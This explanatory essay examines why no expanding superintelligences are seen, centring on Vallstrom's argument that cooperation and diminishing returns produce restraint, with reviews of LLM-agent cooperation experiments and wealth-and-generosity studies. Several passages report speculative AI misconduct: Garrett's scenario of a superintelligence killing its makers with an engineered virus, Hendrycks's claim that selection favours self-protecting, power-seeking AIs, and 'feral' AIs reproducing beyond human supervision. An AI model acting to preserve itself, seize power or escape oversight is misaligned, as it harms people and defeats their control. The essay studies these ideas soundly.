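# Cooperation, competition and diminishing returns as explanations for the absence of visible superintelligences

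## The absence of visible superintelligences and why it needs explaining

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between reasons to expect many old civilisations and the lack of any evidence of them. The Milky Way is about ten billion years old and contains at least a hundred billion stars. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 86 per cent of all the stars ever born in the galaxy are older than the Sun. If technological life arose near even a few of those stars, some of it probably began hundreds of millions of years before humanity. Yet nobody has found a probe, signal or large structure from another civilisation.

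One version of the paradox concerns machines. A superintelligence is an artificial mind, or system of minds, far more capable than humans at nearly every task. It would face fewer obstacles to interstellar travel than a living crew, and it might outlast the species that built it. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026), a paper about population decline in technological species, restates the paradox as: "Why don't we see machines and AIs colonizing the galaxy?"

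The Fermi paradox takes its name from a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his companions where everybody was. Fermi published nothing on the subject. Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, used letters that the three surviving guests wrote in 1984 to argue that Fermi doubted interstellar travel but not the existence of extraterrestrials. One guest, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, that civilisations might not last long enough to attempt it, or that they might always judge it "not worth the effort". The idea that expansion is not worthwhile is therefore about as old as the question. The phrase "Fermi paradox" first appeared in print in 1977, two years after the argument that gave the paradox its force.

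### Hart's argument

The astronomer Michael Hart made that argument in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975). He started from the observation, which he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from outer space are on Earth now. If such beings existed elsewhere in the galaxy, he reasoned, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled the galaxy, as humans settled the Earth. Since they are not here, he concluded that they do not exist. This deduction works only if nothing else explains Fact A, and Hart sorted the rival explanations into four groups: physical (interstellar travel is infeasible), sociological (the extraterrestrials chose not to come), temporal (they have not had time) and past visits (they came and did not stay).

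Hart answered the physical explanations with engineering estimates. A one-way trip to Sirius at a tenth of the speed of light takes 88 years, so a crew might survive it in suspended animation, or several generations might share the voyage. A ship that turned a third of its fusion energy into motion would need to set out with about nine times its own weight in fuel to reach that speed and stop again, which Hart considered modest.

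The temporal explanations fail on arithmetic. At a tenth of light speed, each light-year takes ten years, so

50,000 light-years ÷ 0.1 light-years per year = 500,000 years.

That is one part in 20,000 of the galaxy's age. Other distances and speeds give different figures but lead to the same conclusion. Hart estimated 650,000 years to cross most of the galaxy, and roughly double that if each colony waits as long as the voyage took before sending out its own ships. Vidal and colleagues use the galaxy's full diameter of 100,000 light-years, which would take a million years to cross, and note that a traveller at this speed could have crossed it 4,500 times since the Earth formed. Even at a hundredth of light speed, the full crossing takes ten million years, a thousandth of the time available.

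Real settlers would hop from star to star, which would lengthen the journey, but the detours would have to be enormous to matter. Even if they doubled the distance, crossing 50,000 light-years would take a million years, one part in 10,000 of the galaxy's age. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, by the mathematician Daniel Vallstrom (2022), includes an appendix with an algorithm for settling a galaxy quickly, but argues that hardly anyone would want to settle one that way.

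Hart pointed out that a temporal explanation requires a coincidence. If filling the galaxy takes two million years, a generous estimate, the first species able and willing to travel would have taken about 5,000 times that long to appear, and humanity, the second, would have appeared less than two million years later.

His reply to the sociological explanations matters most here, because any theory of voluntary restraint is one of them. Suppose the inhabitants of a planet around Vega preferred spiritual contemplation to exploration in 600,000 BC. That would explain their absence then, but cultures change, so the preference would have to persist through every later millennium. It would also have to hold among the unrelated inhabitants of every other system. A mechanism that restrains 90 per cent of civilisations doesn't explain Fact A, because the other 10 per cent would have come.

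Gray objects that none of this amounts to a paradox. He reads Hart's argument as a *reductio ad absurdum* (a refutation by deriving a false consequence) that assumes without proof that interstellar travel is feasible, that settlers would fill the galaxy quickly, that Earth would be among the worlds they took, and that the galaxy would stay settled for millions or billions of years. Vidal and colleagues add that nobody has searched systematically for probes, even in the solar system. Both criticisms weaken Hart's conclusion that no one else exists, but they do much less to dismiss the question of why we see no one else. *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), a reply to Gray, treats Fermi's exact words as beside the point and places the puzzle within a wider "Great Silence", which does not depend on interstellar travel. The question is still worth answering, because if old civilisations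 are common, then at least one of the assumptions Gray lists is false or the searches have missed something.

### Self-replicating probes

The physicist Frank Tipler based his whole 1980 argument on robots, which Hart had mentioned in a single sentence. Tipler's robots were self-replicating probes, machines that travel to another star, build copies of themselves from local material and send the copies on. He assumed a constructor of roughly human intelligence and the rockets of his own day, and calculated that such machines could explore or colonise the galaxy in under 300 million years. They would spread far more slowly than Hart's settlers, but would still need only 3 per cent of the galaxy's age. In *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, a 1982 letter to *Physics Today*, the biologist Leonard Ornstein observed that using machines spared Tipler the cost of supporting humanoid colonists and the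 problem of their fragility.

Engineers have partly specified such a probe. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (Ellery, 2022) describes Robert Freitas's 1980 design, in which a fusion-powered starship delivers a 450-tonne robotic factory. The factory grows to full capacity after landing, with excavators, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory and assembly robots. Ellery thinks that 3D printing could merge several of these units. His group has printed electric motors, and he argues that if humans are already developing self-replication, other technological species would have done so too. This inference is a little hasty, since a printed motor is far from a factory that copies itself unattended.

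Self-replicating probes would require few resources from the launching civilisation, which would build only the first few and let them make the rest from local asteroids. If every probe made two working copies, 37 generations would produce more probes than the galaxy's hundred billion stars, so the pace of expansion would depend on travel time rather than manufacturing. Even without full self-replication, the effort required looks small. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, considers a ten-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of light speed. Its kinetic energy is about 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, less than the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre near Earth's orbit in half a day. About 10,000 star systems lie within 100 light-years, and reaching all of them over 10,000 years would take one launch a year.

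Machines therefore make the assumptions Gray questioned about feasibility and speed more plausible, and they make it harder to believe that Earth would escape a visit. But they also require a new assumption. Gray notes that Tipler's probes would presumably have to run for hundreds of millions of years, following orders "without question or deviation or evolution". Copies made from copies over that time might well vary, and selection would then act on them. Much of the dispute between those who expect restraint and those who expect expansion is about what selection would favour in such machines.

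### The Kardashev scale

A small probe is hard to notice from another star. Heavy use of power is not, and the usual measure of it comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 wanted to know how powerful a radio transmitter an extraterrestrial civilisation could run. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, gives his original figures. A Type I civilisation uses about 4 × 10¹² watts, Kardashev's estimate for humanity at the time. Type II commands the output of its star, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun, and Type III the output of a galaxy, which he put at 4 × 10³⁷ watts. Many later writers took Type I to mean all the power that a planet receives from its star. Researchers now often use a continuous index,

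K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10,

where P is power in watts and each whole step multiplies power by ten billion. On world energy figures for 2025, Gurses places humanity at K = 0.73.

A Type III civilisation would probably have to surround most of a galaxy's stars with energy collectors, as *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) points out. Each of these structures, called a Dyson sphere, would absorb its star's light and re-emit the energy as infrared waste heat, which telescopes can look for.

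The Kardashev scale helps separate two absences: no extraterrestrials are here, and no known galaxy looks like the work of a Type III civilisation. An explanation may account for only one of these. Probes could visit every star in a galaxy while using so little power that the galaxy looked natural from outside. A civilisation might also rebuild its own galaxy without ever reaching ours. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) considers this second possibility. Hart's conclusion could be correct for the Milky Way even if extraterrestrials are common elsewhere, and observations of other galaxies could test this idea.

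### Three kinds of answer

Superintelligences may seldom arise, they may arise and not spread, or they may spread unseen.

The astronomer Michael Garrett gives a reason of the first sort in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He argues that AI could be a "Great Filter", a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming a lasting, widespread civilisation. AI advances quickly because it is mostly a matter of computation, while settling other planets runs into the limits of energy, materials and bodies, so a species meets the dangers of AI while it still lives on one planet. Rival groups may turn AI into weapons and start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence may destroy its makers, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett therefore expects a technical civilisation to last 100 to 200 years. He uses this lifetime, L, in the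 Drake equation, which estimates the number N of communicating civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which they appear by how long they last. With optimistic values for the origin of life and intelligence, N ≈ 0.01 L, which gives one or two civilisations at any time, so few that radio searches would probably miss them.

This may account for missing biological civilisations, but Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that the machines that replace their makers should themselves show up in searches. Garrett himself writes that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well adapted to space travel and could spread through the galaxy, which strengthens the objection. The machines perish with their makers only in his war scenario. For the filter to explain the absence of superintelligences, war would have to come first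 nearly every time, or the surviving machines would have to fail soon afterwards. Otherwise superintelligences exist, and one still has to explain why they stayed at home or how they escaped notice.

Vallstrom develops the answer that superintelligences show restraint, meaning that they could expand but do not. The astronomer Sergey Popov made a related proposal in 2026. As Ivliev summarises it, civilisations hand more and more of their decisions to AI, and a rational AI sees little point in galactic expansion if the main motives for it are prestige and romance.

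Ivliev draws nearly the opposite lesson. He thinks rational machines would expand to insure against disaster and preserve knowledge, but through small, scattered probes that leave few traces. He still thinks some artefact should have turned up nearby, so he concludes that no old civilisation with self-extending industry in space probably ever arose within reach of the solar system.

### Vallstrom's argument

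Vallstrom's case for restraint runs in five links.

1. **Selection favours cooperation.** Vallstrom explains the basis of morality as a set of adaptations to problems of cooperation. He uses "evolution" broadly, so that AIs come under the same pressure as living things if they meet the conditions for it, which are normally variation, inheritance and unequal success in leaving copies.
2. **Plenty strengthens the tendency.** As material safety and wealth increase, more cooperation becomes adaptive, for humans, for other societies and for AIs.
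3. **Returns to resources diminish.** Each further unit of matter or energy brings less benefit than the one before. Vallstrom adopts a strict definition, under which benefit eventually grows more slowly than any root of the resource.
4. **Old societies give way to AIs.** Super-AIs, his term for superintelligences, are probably feasible and fitter than the societies that build them, and the cooperative pressure of link 1 applies to them as well.
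5. **So no one fills galaxies.** Cooperative minds that gain little from additional resources have, "on the whole", no incentive to colonise entire galaxies.

The paper is a single-author preprint that Vallstrom posted online in May 2022. It has been on a second preprint server since April 2024, and he revised it there a month later. It is a work of argument, with mathematical models of cooperation and fairness and some simulation software in the appendices. According to Williams (2023), in *Why don't we see robotic civilizations rapidly expanding across the universe?*, Vallstrom also suggests that super-AIs worried about the far future might draw galaxies together into larger clusters before cosmic expansion carries them out of reach. This is hard to reconcile with link 3. Minds with little use for a second galaxy would have little reason to move whole galaxies, unless surviving in the very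 long run takes more than a modest stock of resources.

Links 1, 2 and 3 make separate claims about evolution, the behaviour of the wealthy and the value of resources, and the next three sections test them in that order. Link 4 matters less, because the puzzle is already about superintelligences. Link 5 is the most vulnerable, because the words "on the whole" allow exceptions, and by Hart's reasoning a single exception could fill the galaxy in a few million years. Vallstrom's conclusion therefore needs either restraint in every civilisation or something that stops the civilisations that lack it. The later sections on competition and on whether restraint could hold in every civilisation address this problem.

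## How selection can favour cooperation among advanced minds

Vallstrom's first link is that selection favours cooperation. Biologists know several mechanisms by which selection can favour individuals that help others, and in most of them the helper eventually receives help in return. Without such a mechanism, helpers should die out, because an individual that helps others to its own detriment should leave fewer descendants than one that accepts help and gives none. Each mechanism works only in certain circumstances, which superintelligences might or might not share.

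### Sharing as insurance

Vallstrom imagines four equally skilled foragers, each searching a separate part of the land. Two are inclined to share and two are not. By chance, one sharer and one non-sharer bring home large hauls, and the other two find nothing. The lucky sharer feeds the unlucky one, who survives. The lucky non-sharer keeps everything, and the other non-sharer starves. Later, the two who had plenty both find nothing. The companion the sharer saved now has food and feeds her, but the remaining non-sharer dies.

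Sharing works here because food brings diminishing returns. A surplus meal is worth much more to someone hungry than to someone who has just eaten, so the lucky forager gives up almost nothing and gains a friend who may help in bad times. Foraging is uncertain enough for this to matter. Vallstrom cites a finding that Hadza hunters pursuing large game averaged one success in 37 hunting days during the wet season. At that rate, a lone hunter has about a 44 per cent chance of killing nothing in 30 hunting days. If ten such hunters pooled their meat, and their luck was independent, all ten would fail in only about one such period in 3,700.

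Sharing food gives foragers much less insurance if they all run short at once, as in a drought. The insurance also breaks down if some foragers can accept food and never return it. Vallstrom's story leaves out such foragers, because in it sharers deal only with sharers and non-sharers only with non-sharers. Cooperation can last only if something denies its benefits to those who take without giving.

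### Repeated dealings

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, uses the customary payoffs, in points per round:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
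| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players who meet once will therefore both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

The prospect of another meeting changes the calculation. Let w be the probability, after each round, that the same two players will meet again. If both always cooperate, each expects

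3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w).

Now suppose that one player always defects, and that the partner cooperates until the first betrayal and never again. The defector gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, an expected total of 5 + w / (1 − w). Cooperating is at least as good when

3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w),

which simplifies to w ≥ 1/2.

Sustaining cooperation with a forgiving partner requires a higher probability, w, of meeting again than with an unforgiving one. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Against it, a player can defect once, accept one round of punishment and then return to mutual cooperation. The player scores 5 and then 0 over those two rounds, instead of 3 and 3, so steady cooperation does at least as well only if 3 + 3w ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. At w = 2/3, a pair meets three times on average.

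Reciprocity can also be hard to start. Let w be 0.9, so that a pair meets ten times on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 30 each, two constant defectors earn 10 each, and a tit-for-tat player who meets a constant defector earns 9. A lone reciprocator therefore earns slightly less than the defectors around it. But a few reciprocators can out-earn the defectors and spread if more than one in 21 of their pairings is with another reciprocator.

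Two superintelligences at neighbouring stars would in one sense have ideal conditions for reciprocity, since neither could easily move away and both might last for millions of years. But if they were ten light-years apart, each would wait twenty years for an answer to any move, and w, the probability of another round, would have to account for everything that might end the relationship during that time.

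### Reputation and choice of partner

Help can also return from a third party who has heard about it. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a game that excludes direct repayment. Players meet in random pairs, and no pair ever meets twice. One player, the donor, may pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. In the next round the donor becomes a recipient, with a new partner. Suppose everyone learns what everyone else has done, and donors help only players who have never defected. A donor then weighs a cost of c now against a benefit of b one round later. If a payoff one round away counts for a fraction γ of its present value, helping pays when

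γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b.

Help that costs 1 and is worth 5 therefore requires a γ of only 0.2.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that self-interested players never help if only the two players involved learn what happened, or if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to help in the last round, so nobody has a reason to help in the one before it, and so on back to the start. Even in an endless game with public gossip, it remains stable for everyone to refuse to help, so reputation makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

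Reputation matters more when individuals can choose their partners. Vallstrom draws on the work of Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard, who in 2011 modelled the evolution of fairness as a biological market. An individual who keeps too much of a joint gain can lose partners to others who offer more. But when few individuals are making offers, a partner who rejects a low offer may not get another, so offers fall.

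Vallstrom's own simulation adds diminishing returns to this kind of market. Each round has two cycles of bargaining. In the first, a proposer divides a pie with a responder. The roles are fixed and proposers do not outnumber responders, which pushes offers down. In the second, the program ranks individuals by how cooperative they are and pairs the upper half with the lower half in order, so more generous individuals get better partners. The most cooperative individual makes an offer to the most cooperative member of the lower half, the second most cooperative to the next, and so on.

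If responders add nothing to the proposer's gain in the second cycle, offers settle at around half the pie. If cooperative responders do add to it, proposers compete for the best of them and eventually offer more than half. In a version that keeps the first offer from falling far below the second, the first offer also rises above half. Because returns diminish, keeping 90 per cent of a pie is hardly better than keeping 60 per cent, so the best size for an offer depends on its effect on later partnerships.

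Vallstrom reports only the direction of these results, without figures. Much of the effect also comes from the pairing rule, which by design rewards cooperative individuals with cooperative partners. The simulation shows that fair or generous dealing can evolve among minds that can recognise and choose good partners, but it leaves open whether superintelligences would be able to do this.

### Whether selection applies to machines

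The three conditions for selection (variation, inheritance and unequal success in leaving copies) do not require genes or cells. Current AI systems already loosely meet them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) points out that AI models vary through training, multiply through deployment and distillation (training one model to imitate another), and compete for computing power, money and attention.

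Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, deliberately created the three conditions. Twenty agents, all running the same language model, answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions each received. Agents with altered copies of a successful agent's prompt replaced those that went bankrupt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent. In a market that charged for the length of each answer and ignored mistakes, accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent. In a control with random removal and copying, accuracy rose to 67 per cent, but the change was not statistically significant over ten runs.

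No agent had access to the payment rule or any feedback, so none could have planned how to succeed. The second market did not penalise accuracy, but accuracy collapsed there because a model that writes out less of its working makes more mistakes. Selection can therefore change machines that are not trying to compete, and it can alter traits that nobody meant to reward or punish. Cooperativeness could spread or disappear as a side effect in the same way.

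Humans designed and ran that market. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call this a "breeder" setting, in which people choose the selection criteria and control reproduction. They contrast it with an "ecosystem" setting, in which selection arises from an open environment. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable tests of how far a given system can evolve.

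The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio wrote in a 2024 article in *Scientific American* that posthuman evolution will not involve natural selection and so "need not be aggressive or expansionist at all". Living things seek territory because their ancestors competed for it, and machines that redesign themselves deliberately might not have that urge.

Walton replies in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox* that selection is hard to escape on a galactic scale. An AI spread over many star systems cannot keep its copies identical, because signals between them travel no faster than light. Each copy must also adapt to the energy and materials it finds, so the copies diverge. This leads to variation, inheritance and unequal success, which are the conditions for selection. To avoid evolving, an AI would have to stay at home. Walton also finds it implausible that an AI would be aggressive enough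 to destroy its makers yet have no interest in expanding.

The argument about light is strong for machines that have already begun to spread, but it gives a single AI at its home star no reason to start. A reader commenting on Walton's essay adds that evolved beings repeat behaviour that worked for their ancestors rather than maximising anything, and that this behaviour has never included flying to the stars. Walton answers that colonising space was impossible until intelligence appeared, and he sees no barrier for a machine adapted to living there.

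Vallstrom expects restraint because selection continues and rewards cooperation, while Rees and Livio expect it because selection stops. The two explanations cannot both hold for the same machines. A lone superintelligence without rivals or independent copies fits Rees and Livio's account better than Vallstrom's, but it would have nobody to cooperate with, so reciprocity and reputation would not restrain it.

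### What competition would select for

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects selection to produce selfish AIs. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argued that competing companies and armed forces will keep adopting the best-performing systems and giving them more and more independence. The systems that spread will then tend to be those that protect themselves and acquire power.

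The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, share this fear only for AIs that "go feral", reproducing on their own without human supervision. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development before that point with the breeding of dogs, which people selected for friendliness and obedience. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, note that both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as a serious threat but disagree about how near it is. The timing matters a great deal to people alive today but hardly matters for the Fermi paradox, because superintelligences that had outlived their makers by a billion years would have been feral for nearly all of that time.

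Even if such machines were selfish towards humans, that would not settle how they treat each other. Lo and Zhao's mathematical model helps to separate these two questions. Copies of one AI share software and hardware, so a single failure can affect them all. If humans then give priority to restoring the AIs that have helped them, helping humans works as insurance, much as sharing food does for Vallstrom's foragers. Selection can favour this help even though it uses some of the AIs' resources in ordinary times.

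Helpful AIs can lose this advantage in two ways. If humans restore helpful and unhelpful AIs alike, the helpful ones spend effort on helping and get nothing extra in return. And if AIs become able to restore themselves, they no longer need humans to do it. This kind of cooperation protects a partner only while that partner has something to offer. Two superintelligences of similar power might keep needing each other indefinitely, but a young civilisation could offer an old one very little.

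Competition among advanced minds could leave many types coexisting rather than a single ruthless one. Ocean plankton compete hard for the same light and nutrients, yet many species live side by side. One reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage shrinks as it becomes common because other types gain by exploiting or countering it. Each organism also has limited energy, so using more for one ability leaves less for the rest, and every new species creates niches for others. Competing AIs might stay diverse for the same reasons. Human kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats probably also arose under hard competition, because they helped people form and maintain groups. Machines facing similar problems might develop values that humans would recognise.

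That outcome requires a rough balance of power, so that a coalition can restrain its strongest member. The members must also gain from trade, remember past dealings, communicate well and catch cheats. Machines might do some of this very well, since they could keep exact records for millions of years, exchange thoughts directly and perhaps inspect one another's code before agreeing to anything. But one machine might become far more powerful than all the others combined, and two machines that each had a single goal, opposed to the other's, would have little to trade. A mind with enough computing power might also have no use for general rules such as honesty, because it could work out case by case when betrayal was safe.

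### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test these mechanisms on populations of language models. In a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, which Pilgrim and colleagues summarise, successive generations of agents played a donation game. Populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative, while populations of GPT-4o became less cooperative. The experiment had no control condition without selection, so some of the change might have come from a bias in how new agents rewrote old strategies.

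Zúñiga Bolívar tested four later models from three companies. For each of three prompt styles, every model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agents using these strategies then competed in populations of 12, where those with higher scores were more likely to leave copies, until one attitude had taken over. Each contest was run 500 times. When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, each would have won a third of the runs by chance alone, but aggressive strategies won between 2 and 27 per cent. Cooperative strategies won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and neutral strategies did in the other two. Aggressive strategies did badly because they provoked retaliation. At worst, they scored 45 per cent as much as cooperative ones.

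Mistakes weakened the effect. In one set of runs, aggressive agents began with eight of the twelve places and each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed. Aggressive agents won 52 to 77 per cent of these runs, close to the 67 per cent expected by chance. Without errors, they won less than 67 per cent of the time from the same start. Accidental defections set off retaliation between otherwise cooperative agents, and minds communicating across light-years would presumably make similar mistakes.

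Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that cooperation also depends heavily on group size. They simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant whose strategy came from one of three models given either a selfish or a collective instruction. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy others who earned more. Players were anonymous and saw only how many in their group had cooperated in the previous round.

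The researchers used three games. In the public goods game, players contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. In the collective risk game, they avert a disaster only if at least half of them contribute. In the common pool game, they harvest a stock that regrows unless they take too much. Welfare in the table runs from 0 per cent, the lowest total score possible, to 100 per cent, the highest. All the figures are averages over 100 runs.

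| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Users with collective aims, groups of 4 | Users with collective aims, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The public goods game shows most clearly why group size matters. The game doubles all contributions and divides the total equally among n players, so a player who contributes 1 gets back 2/n of it. That is half the contribution in a group of 4 and about 3 per cent in a group of 64. A player in an anonymous crowd also cannot reward a particular helper or shun a particular cheat. A galaxy with a handful of superintelligences might therefore stay cooperative more easily than one with thousands, unless those thousands could keep track of one another.

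Reputation can make up for the lack of repeated meetings. Zhu and colleagues ran their donation game five times with each of eight language models. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These four never cooperated when agents could not share information. When recipients could broadcast comments about donors, the same four cooperated in 69 to 100 per cent of rounds on average, although results for the two least cooperative varied widely between runs. Agents gradually stopped helping one that always defected. Most models also withstood pairs of cheating agents that praised each other and slandered everyone else.

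However, the reasoning models mostly refused to help when they knew which round would be the last, even when gossip was available. Some of the ordinary chat models kept helping when it did not benefit them. Better reasoning thus made cooperation more sensitive to incentives. Superintelligences might likewise cooperate or defect very reliably, depending on which served them.

None of these agents is close to superintelligent. As Vallstrom acknowledges, they also learned from human writing, which is full of ideas about fairness. The results are better evidence about the conditions in which cooperation spreads than about what an ancient machine would value.

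### From cooperation to restraint

Even if the conditions hold and old superintelligences deal fairly with one another, reciprocity, reputation and partner choice give them no reason to leave an unoccupied star system alone unless some other mind has an interest in it. An empty system contains no one who could return a favour, report bad behaviour or choose a different partner.

Two civilisations that want the same region may cooperate by agreeing on a boundary and each settling its own side. Cooperators might also expand better than rivals because they waste less on fighting, share what they learn and can sustain projects for thousands of years. A Type III civilisation would probably need cooperation on an enormous scale.

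Vallstrom argues only briefly that cooperation leads to restraint, writing that cooperative societies ought to need a good reason to build something with as large an impact as a Type III civilisation. He also suggests that they could form cliques that share information, so that no member would need to repeat another's explorations. This would reduce the number of probes, but someone would still have to make the first survey, and sharing information would not meet a demand for energy or matter.

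The common pool game is the closest of these experiments to a case of restraint, but its reason for restraint does not carry over well to stars. Players hold back because the stock regrows and overuse ruins it for everyone. Stars do not regrow, and they burn their fuel whether or not anyone collects the light, so leaving one unused preserves little for later. Expansion might still harm others, for instance by destroying young biospheres or starting conflicts, which would give cooperative minds a reason to avoid it. But that reason would apply only to inhabited systems and their surroundings. To explain why minds would also leave lifeless, unclaimed systems unsettled, Vallstrom has to rely on his other claims, that plenty makes minds more considerate and that further resources would bring them too little to be worth the trouble.

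## Evidence on whether wealth makes people more cooperative

The second step in Vallstrom's argument is that people cooperate more as they become wealthier and materially safer, because those with plenty lose little by sharing. He expects the effect to be strongest once extra resources add little to well-being, and he assumes that other things stay equal. Media that spread misinformation and division, for example, could reduce cooperation even as wealth grows. This assumption makes the prediction hard to refute, because other things never stay equal in real societies.

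The human evidence bears on whether richer people cooperate more than poorer people in the same society, whether societies cooperate more as they grow richer, and whether wealth itself causes these differences, rather than education, institutions or something else that tends to accompany it. Vallstrom's argument depends on the causal claim, but most of the data concern the other two.

### Income and well-being

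Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used smartphone prompts to ask 33,391 employed American adults how they felt, typically three times a day for several weeks. Average happiness rose with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income was associated with about the same gain. On that curve, the gain associated with an extra $10,000 a year is about eight times as large at an income of $20,000 as at $200,000.

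A 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton had instead found that happiness stopped rising at about $75,000. Killingsworth and Kahneman later reanalysed the smartphone data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, starting at about $100,000. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above that income than below it. The 2010 survey missed this rise because it asked yes-or-no questions, and most people with high incomes already gave the happiest possible answers.

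Even the smaller plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected that the reanalysis borrowed its threshold from the 2010 study and fitted separate lines on either side, which allowed happiness to jump at $100,000. When he estimated the curve without a fixed threshold, he found no strong evidence of flattening. M. Bennedsen (2024) chose the threshold that best fitted the data and put the plateau at around $200,000. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, showed that this plateau disappears if the two lines have to meet. The best-fitting threshold then moves to $500,000, and the data contain only one income bracket above that.

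Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compares the life satisfaction of 33,269 Americans with a wide range of incomes to that of two groups of wealthy people, of 49 and 2,129, from earlier studies. Average life satisfaction was just above 4 on a 7-point scale for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest groups, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*.

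All these studies compare different people, so they cannot show that money made anyone happier. Day-to-day happiness also differs little with income. In the smartphone data, median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000. Money may also be a poor measure of the resources people live on. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* reports an average life satisfaction of 6.8 out of 10 across 19 communities, most with estimated cash incomes below $1,000 per person per year.

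If well-being rises logarithmically with income, a favour of fixed size reduces the giver's well-being less as income rises. That is enough for Vallstrom's prediction, which doesn't require well-being to plateau. But giving up a fixed share of income, such as a tenth, reduces well-being by the same amount at every income, so wealth doesn't make that easier.

Vallstrom also relies on *A good life for all within planetary boundaries* (O'Neill, Fanning and colleagues, 2018), which compares seven measures of environmental pressure, such as carbon emissions and material use, with eleven social outcomes in nearly 150 countries. Where the two were related, countries that used more resources had better social outcomes, but the gains shrank as resource use rose. The exception was equality, which rose linearly with resource use. The paper concludes that many wealthy countries could use far fewer resources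 without affecting social outcomes.

Diminishing returns have so far not been enough to make those countries use fewer resources, however. The United States met nine of the eleven social thresholds but exceeded its per-person share of sustainable use on all seven environmental measures. The outcomes closest to cooperation, such as social support and democratic quality, were only loosely related to resource use.

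### Rich and poor households

In *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) tested whether richer people are more helpful. They put envelopes addressed to someone else through the doors of 180 rich and 180 poor households in a medium-sized Dutch city. Average wealth was about €2.5 million for the rich households and about €27,000 for the poor ones. Each envelope was semi-transparent and held a card from a grandfather to his grandson. Half also held a banknote. The other half held a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use, so a household gained nothing by keeping it.

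In a further test, the researchers offered other households €20 to post an envelope.

| What the household received | Rich households that posted it | Poor households that posted it |
|---|---|---|
| Misdelivered letter with cash | 77% | 28% |
| Misdelivered letter with a transfer card | 86% | 48% |
| Offer of €20 for posting an envelope | 69% | 60% |

Poor households' greater need for cash cannot explain the whole difference, because rich households also returned more of the transfer cards. The researchers also ruled out several practical causes. Postal workers delivered all but one of 85 correctly addressed control letters, and 89 per cent of surveyed tenants in social housing knew they could return a letter by dropping it in a public mailbox. Rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a transfer card after the researchers allowed for the time since payday and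 the distance to a mailbox.

An earlier version of the study, which Vallstrom cites, drew a different conclusion from the same kind of comparison. *Are the Rich More Selfish than the Poor*, by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, found no difference in social preferences after allowing for the pressures of poverty and the lower value of money to the rich. That interpretation fits Vallstrom's argument quite well, since he expects abundance to make helping less of a sacrifice, whether or not it makes anyone kinder. It also implies that the rich would help less if helping became a greater sacrifice.

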